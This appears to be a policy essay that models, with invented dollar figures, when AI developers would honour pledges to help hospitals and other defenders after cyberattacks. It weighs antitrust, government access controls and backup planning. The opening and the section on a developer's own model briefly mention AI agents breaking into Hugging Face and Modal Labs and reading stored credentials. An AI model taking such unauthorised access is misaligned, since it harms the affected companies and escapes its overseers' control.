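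The attack was also a correlated crisis. The agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems and read hundreds of its stored credentials, so the company had to secure its own network while Hugging Face was dealing with the damage to its servers. A hospital that relied on OpenAI could have found the company's security engineers busy when it needed them, and might also have lost time before anyone at OpenAI understood the problem.

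## What the theory predicts for AI developers' crisis pledges

AI developers gave defenders a good deal of help in 2026, but none has publicly faced an urgent and very expensive request. The helping condition, S + M + F + T ≥ C, predicts whether a developer would agree to one. The table applies it to four crises, using invented figures in millions of dollars. F stays at 12, and M and T are zero, so the developer weighs only its own stake (S) and its future trust (F) against the cost (C).

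| Crisis | S | F | S + F | C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on one hospital network | 4 | 12 | 16 | 10 | The developer helps |
| Attacks on many networks at once | 4 | 12 | 16 | 40 | It rations help or withholds it |
| Damage done by the developer's own model | 15 | 12 | 27 | 30 | It narrowly refuses |
| An attack on a rival developer | −8 | 12 | 4 | 10 | It refuses |

### An attack on one network

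The developer helps a single network because the benefit of 16 exceeds the cost of 10. The fees alone would not be enough, since they come to 4, less than half of the cost. The developer therefore helps only if trust is worth at least 1.5 a year. If trust were worth 1 a year instead of 3, F would be 4, the total benefit would be 8, and the developer would refuse.

A value of 3 is more plausible for a company with many public-sector customers. OpenAI says more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT and its September agreement makes about 23 million eligible. The officials who buy for them would probably notice if OpenAI left a public hospital offline, though nobody has measured how many would switch suppliers.

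A water utility that uses the model on free credits pays no fees, so S is close to zero. The developer would still help, since helping is worth 12 to it and costs 10, but only while trust is worth at least 2.5 a year.

### Attacks on many networks at once

Suppose attackers disable 20 networks in the same week. The developer now has to take engineers and computing power away from other work, so each rescue costs it 40, far more than 16.

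Computing power was already scarce in 2026. The price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract rose 60 per cent in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. The same article says Google shifted computing power to another project from a team led by Noam Shazeer, a researcher it had paid $2.7 billion to bring back. Curry (2026), in *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges*, relays a report that Google also limited Meta's use of its Gemini models, which delayed some of Meta's projects.

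Twenty hospital networks would need far less capacity than Meta, but their claim to it would be weaker because they would hold only a pledge. A customer with a service contract may be able to sue if the developer diverts that customer's capacity to the hospitals.

Skilled people are harder to find at short notice than chips. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident response as resource-intensive and warns that a duty to report incidents does not create the capacity to respond to them. OpenAI already provides access more widely than hands-on help. It says about 2,000 organisations and workspaces have access to Daybreak, while the hands-on pilot with MS-ISAC starts with an "initial group" of defenders.

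The developer may still rescue a few networks. Some engineers will be free at first, so suppose the first rescues cost the usual 10 each, or 6 after subtracting the fees the developer keeps by making them. However many networks it turns away, the most it can lose in reputation is 12. Avoiding that loss justifies two rescues at 6 each, if hospitals would accept two as an honest effort. If hospitals would stop trusting it anyway, it will rescue none. If it is free to choose which two to rescue, it will choose the networks that pay it most.

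The result in this case depends on the high cost of sending people. If the developer instead only opened its model to the hospitals' own repair staff, it would spend 2 per network in normal times. Even if scarcity raised that by 60 per cent, to 3.2, the fees of 4 would cover it, and the developer would give all 20 networks access.

For a single network, preparations worth 12 and a deposit of 15 would again close the gap, with 31 in favor of helping and 28 against. One deposit can't cover all 20 networks, because a developer that forfeits it by refusing to help one loses nothing more by refusing the rest. Each network would need its own preparations and a separate deposit of about 23.4, since trust worth 12, spread over 20 rescues, adds only 0.6 to each.

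### Damage done by the developer's own model

In the third crisis, the developer's own model has broken into the network, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Modal Labs. The developer's stake rises from 4 to 15, because a quick repair reduces the damages it may have to pay and may calm regulators. But C rises to 30. The rescue itself still accounts for 10, and legal exposure adds 20, because the engineers will write messages that the victim's lawyers could later use, and a generous offer of help may look like an admission of fault. The total of 27 is 3 less than C.

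The result depends on the figure of 20 for legal exposure, which is a guess. If the two sides had agreed beforehand that helping was not an admission of fault, and this cut the exposure to 15, C would be 25 and the developer would help. Law firms already give similar advice for other agreements. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, which covers deals between AI companies to slow development, lists liability allocation among the risks the companies must manage.

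An investigation like the Federal Trade Commission's gives a company good reason to treat the victim well, but it also gives the company's lawyers good reason to check every message before an engineer sends it, which slows the repair.

A developer's refusal to help would hurt most in a crisis involving one of its unreleased models, because the victim may have no one else to ask. Outsiders can't examine such a model or read its logs unless the developer lets them. According to Holland & Knight, about 95 per cent of the agents in the July incident ran an internal research model.

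### A rival developer in trouble

If an attack on a competitor would lead some of its customers to switch to the developer, helping means giving up that gain, so S is −8. Adding 12 for trust brings the total to 4, well short of 10. Even 12 may be too high, since hospitals may not care whether one AI company rescues another.

This result depends on the stake S being negative, which it need not be. AI companies increasingly depend on one another for computing power. The Hindustan Times article describes Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as bitter rivals whose companies worked together to secure it. If the rival rents computing power from the developer, and the rival's collapse would end payments worth 8, then S is zero and 12 covers the cost of 10.

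Antitrust law could change that answer, depending on the kind of help. American law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. But the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share certain information for cybersecurity purposes or give each other related assistance, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains. So antitrust law is a poor excuse for refusing to help a competitor repair its servers after an ordinary hack. As of November, however, Congress had extended the Act only until 11 December 2026, and a ten-year renewal was still pending in the defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

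The 2015 law does not cover many newer problems, such as a model that its developer can no longer control. It also leaves doubts about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. Just Security's article supports a bill, introduced in July, that would protect both assistance and coordinated delays when companies act in good faith against listed AI risks. Its authors helped develop the proposal, so they are not neutral about the need for it.

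Agreements to slow down carry the most legal risk. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts may treat a promise between competitors to stop developing products as automatically illegal, without considering its benefits. The Supreme Court has also rejected the defence that competition endangers public safety. A company that decides alone to pause runs little risk, because a violation requires an agreement. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it would therefore be safest if OpenAI stopped on its own, and riskiest if the two companies negotiated terms, as the charter envisages.

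Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has suggested that existing law leaves room for safety cooperation among AI labs and has offered to meet any lab with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a special exemption, though many would welcome official guidance.

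But private parties can also sue, and a company that loses may have to pay three times the damage. Four consumers have already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. If a developer saw a one-in-ten chance of a lawsuit costing 30, C would rise from 10 to 13, and the developer would refuse to help even the rival that rents its computing power.

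### Reasons to expect more help

These cases may be too pessimistic about widespread attacks, because one repair can sometimes help every victim. Suppose attackers got into all 20 networks through the same flaw, and finding and testing a repair costs 40. The repair would restore fees of 4 from each network, or 80 in total, so the developer would pay for it without considering trust. The router flaws that the Polish response team found with OpenAI's help were similar because the manufacturer could send the same fixes to all its customers.

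So in a widespread attack, developers will probably provide patches, warnings and model access to nearly everyone but send engineers to only a few. They also have more to lose than fees, because governments might restrict the whole industry if the public blamed AI models for the attack. That risk would raise S for every developer.

Shared losses can also tempt each developer to wait for another to pay. If four developers each serve five of the networks, each has 20 in fees at stake. Adding trust raises each developer's stake to 32, which is less than the 40 that the repair costs, so none would pay for it alone. Together, though, they have 80 in fees at stake. They would have to split the bill, which is another reason to give joint cyber defence clear legal protection.

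The developers' behaviour so far somewhat supports the hopeful view. In its September agreement, OpenAI cut the licence fee for American public bodies from $15 per user per month to nothing. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland already have access to its cyber models. In each case, OpenAI gave help that cost it little to customers or governments whose trust is valuable, which is where the theory predicts that developers will be generous.

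### When a government controls access

The export controls that made Anthropic disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June lasted 18 days, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Some National Security Agency analysts also heard that they would lose access to Mythos, according to Defense One (2026), although the agency may have kept earlier versions.

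Governments may also claim priority access. Before Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, the White House rejected a plan to add about 70 organisations. Security was one reason. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* also relays a report that officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. According to the newsletter Natural 20, they questioned whether Anthropic could serve many more users without degrading the government's access. Anthropic disputed that capacity was the limit.

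The rules have since become harder to predict. In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), though a White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. By mid-October the administration had not published its framework for frontier models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, a White House official, expects the government to use export controls again against a company that doesn't "cooperate".

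A recipient's chance of getting help is the chance that the developer is willing multiplied by the chance that the government allows it. If restrictions came at random, 18 days of them in a year would block about 5 per cent of rescues. But they may come when help is most needed, because a government is most likely to restrict a powerful cyber model just after a serious attack.

### When to keep a backup

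Suppose half of the hospital network's crises affect it alone and half are widespread. The developer always helps in the first kind and rescues two networks out of 20 in the second, so the overall chance of help, p, is 0.55. Since the network needed a p of at least 0.5, it might drop its backup and save 2 a year.

The network would be mistaken to drop its backup and rely on the pledge, because help fails only in widespread crises, where the loss is 30 instead of 20. Its expected loss from relying on the pledge would be 0.2 × 0.45 × 30, or 2.7 a year. A 5 per cent chance that the government blocks the rescue raises this to about 2.8. Without that risk, the network would need at least a one-in-three chance of help in a widespread crisis before it could drop its backup.

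The reliance condition can also give the lowest p that justifies dropping a backup:

p ≥ 1 − b/(πL).

A cheap backup is worth keeping unless the pledge is very reliable. Suppose a small water utility has a 0.05 chance of a crisis each year, would lose 4 in a crisis without help, and can keep its pumps ready for manual operation for 0.05 a year. It should give up this backup only if p, the probability that the developer keeps its pledge, is at least 0.75. A utility on free credits should doubt that p is that high, because the developer would lose no fees by refusing to help.

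The backup also has to work when the pledge fails. A repair firm that uses the same developer's model would have lost the model in June when its customers did. Suppose the network pays 2 a year for a repair firm that fails in half of all widespread attacks, and the developer rescues one in ten of the networks that the firm fails to restore. The network would still lose 1.35 a year on average, bringing its total cost to 3.35, more than the 2.7 it would lose with no backup. It would do better to spend the money on offline copies of its data and on training staff to work from paper records.

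Britain faced a similar choice when American restrictions cut off its AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models. The institute regained access in October, but Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

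### A pledge that outsiders could test

One developer could turn the August open letter's vague call for support into a promise of its own:

> If an independent assessor finds that an attack has stopped half of an enrolled hospital network's sites from opening patient records for twelve hours, the developer will, within four hours, give the network's repair staff 30 days' free access to its most capable permitted cyber-defence model. It will also send 40 engineers within 24 hours, for up to 30 days. It will keep two such teams ready. If more than two networks qualify, the assessor will send the teams where the most patients are at risk, whatever each network pays. Within 60 days, the developer will publish every request it received, what it sent and when, and each network will confirm or dispute its entry. The pledge ends on 31 December 2028.

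| Term | What it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More hospitals recognise a refusal as a breach, so more of F is at risk | If recognition rises from 50 to 90 per cent, F counts for 10.8 instead of 6, and the total rises from 10 to 14.8 |
| Quantity | It caps C, and the developer can't pass off a telephone call as a rescue | The cost of one rescue stays near 10 instead of growing to 20 |
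| Deadline | It reduces the recipient's loss, but the developer pays to keep staff on call | Engineers who arrive after a day and a half can save 17 of the 20, compared with 8 after six days |
| Priority rule | It raises p for recipients that pay little, and C for the developer | Passing over a network that pays 8 for one that pays 4 costs the developer 4, which trust easily covers |
| Public report | Hospitals with no part in the crisis can react, which F depends on | If only the rescued network could judge the developer, F would be at most 3.2 and the developer would refuse |

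The developer would have to write the same priority rule into its contracts with paying customers, because otherwise those customers could demand the engineers first. It could also add a deposit, which would raise T, and have the assessor decide when the developer forfeits it. The word "permitted" protects the developer if a government restricts its best model, but leaves the hospital with that risk.

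A third network could tell from the limit of two teams that it can count on model access but not on engineers, and would know to keep its backup. The limit may still look stingy beside a general offer of support.
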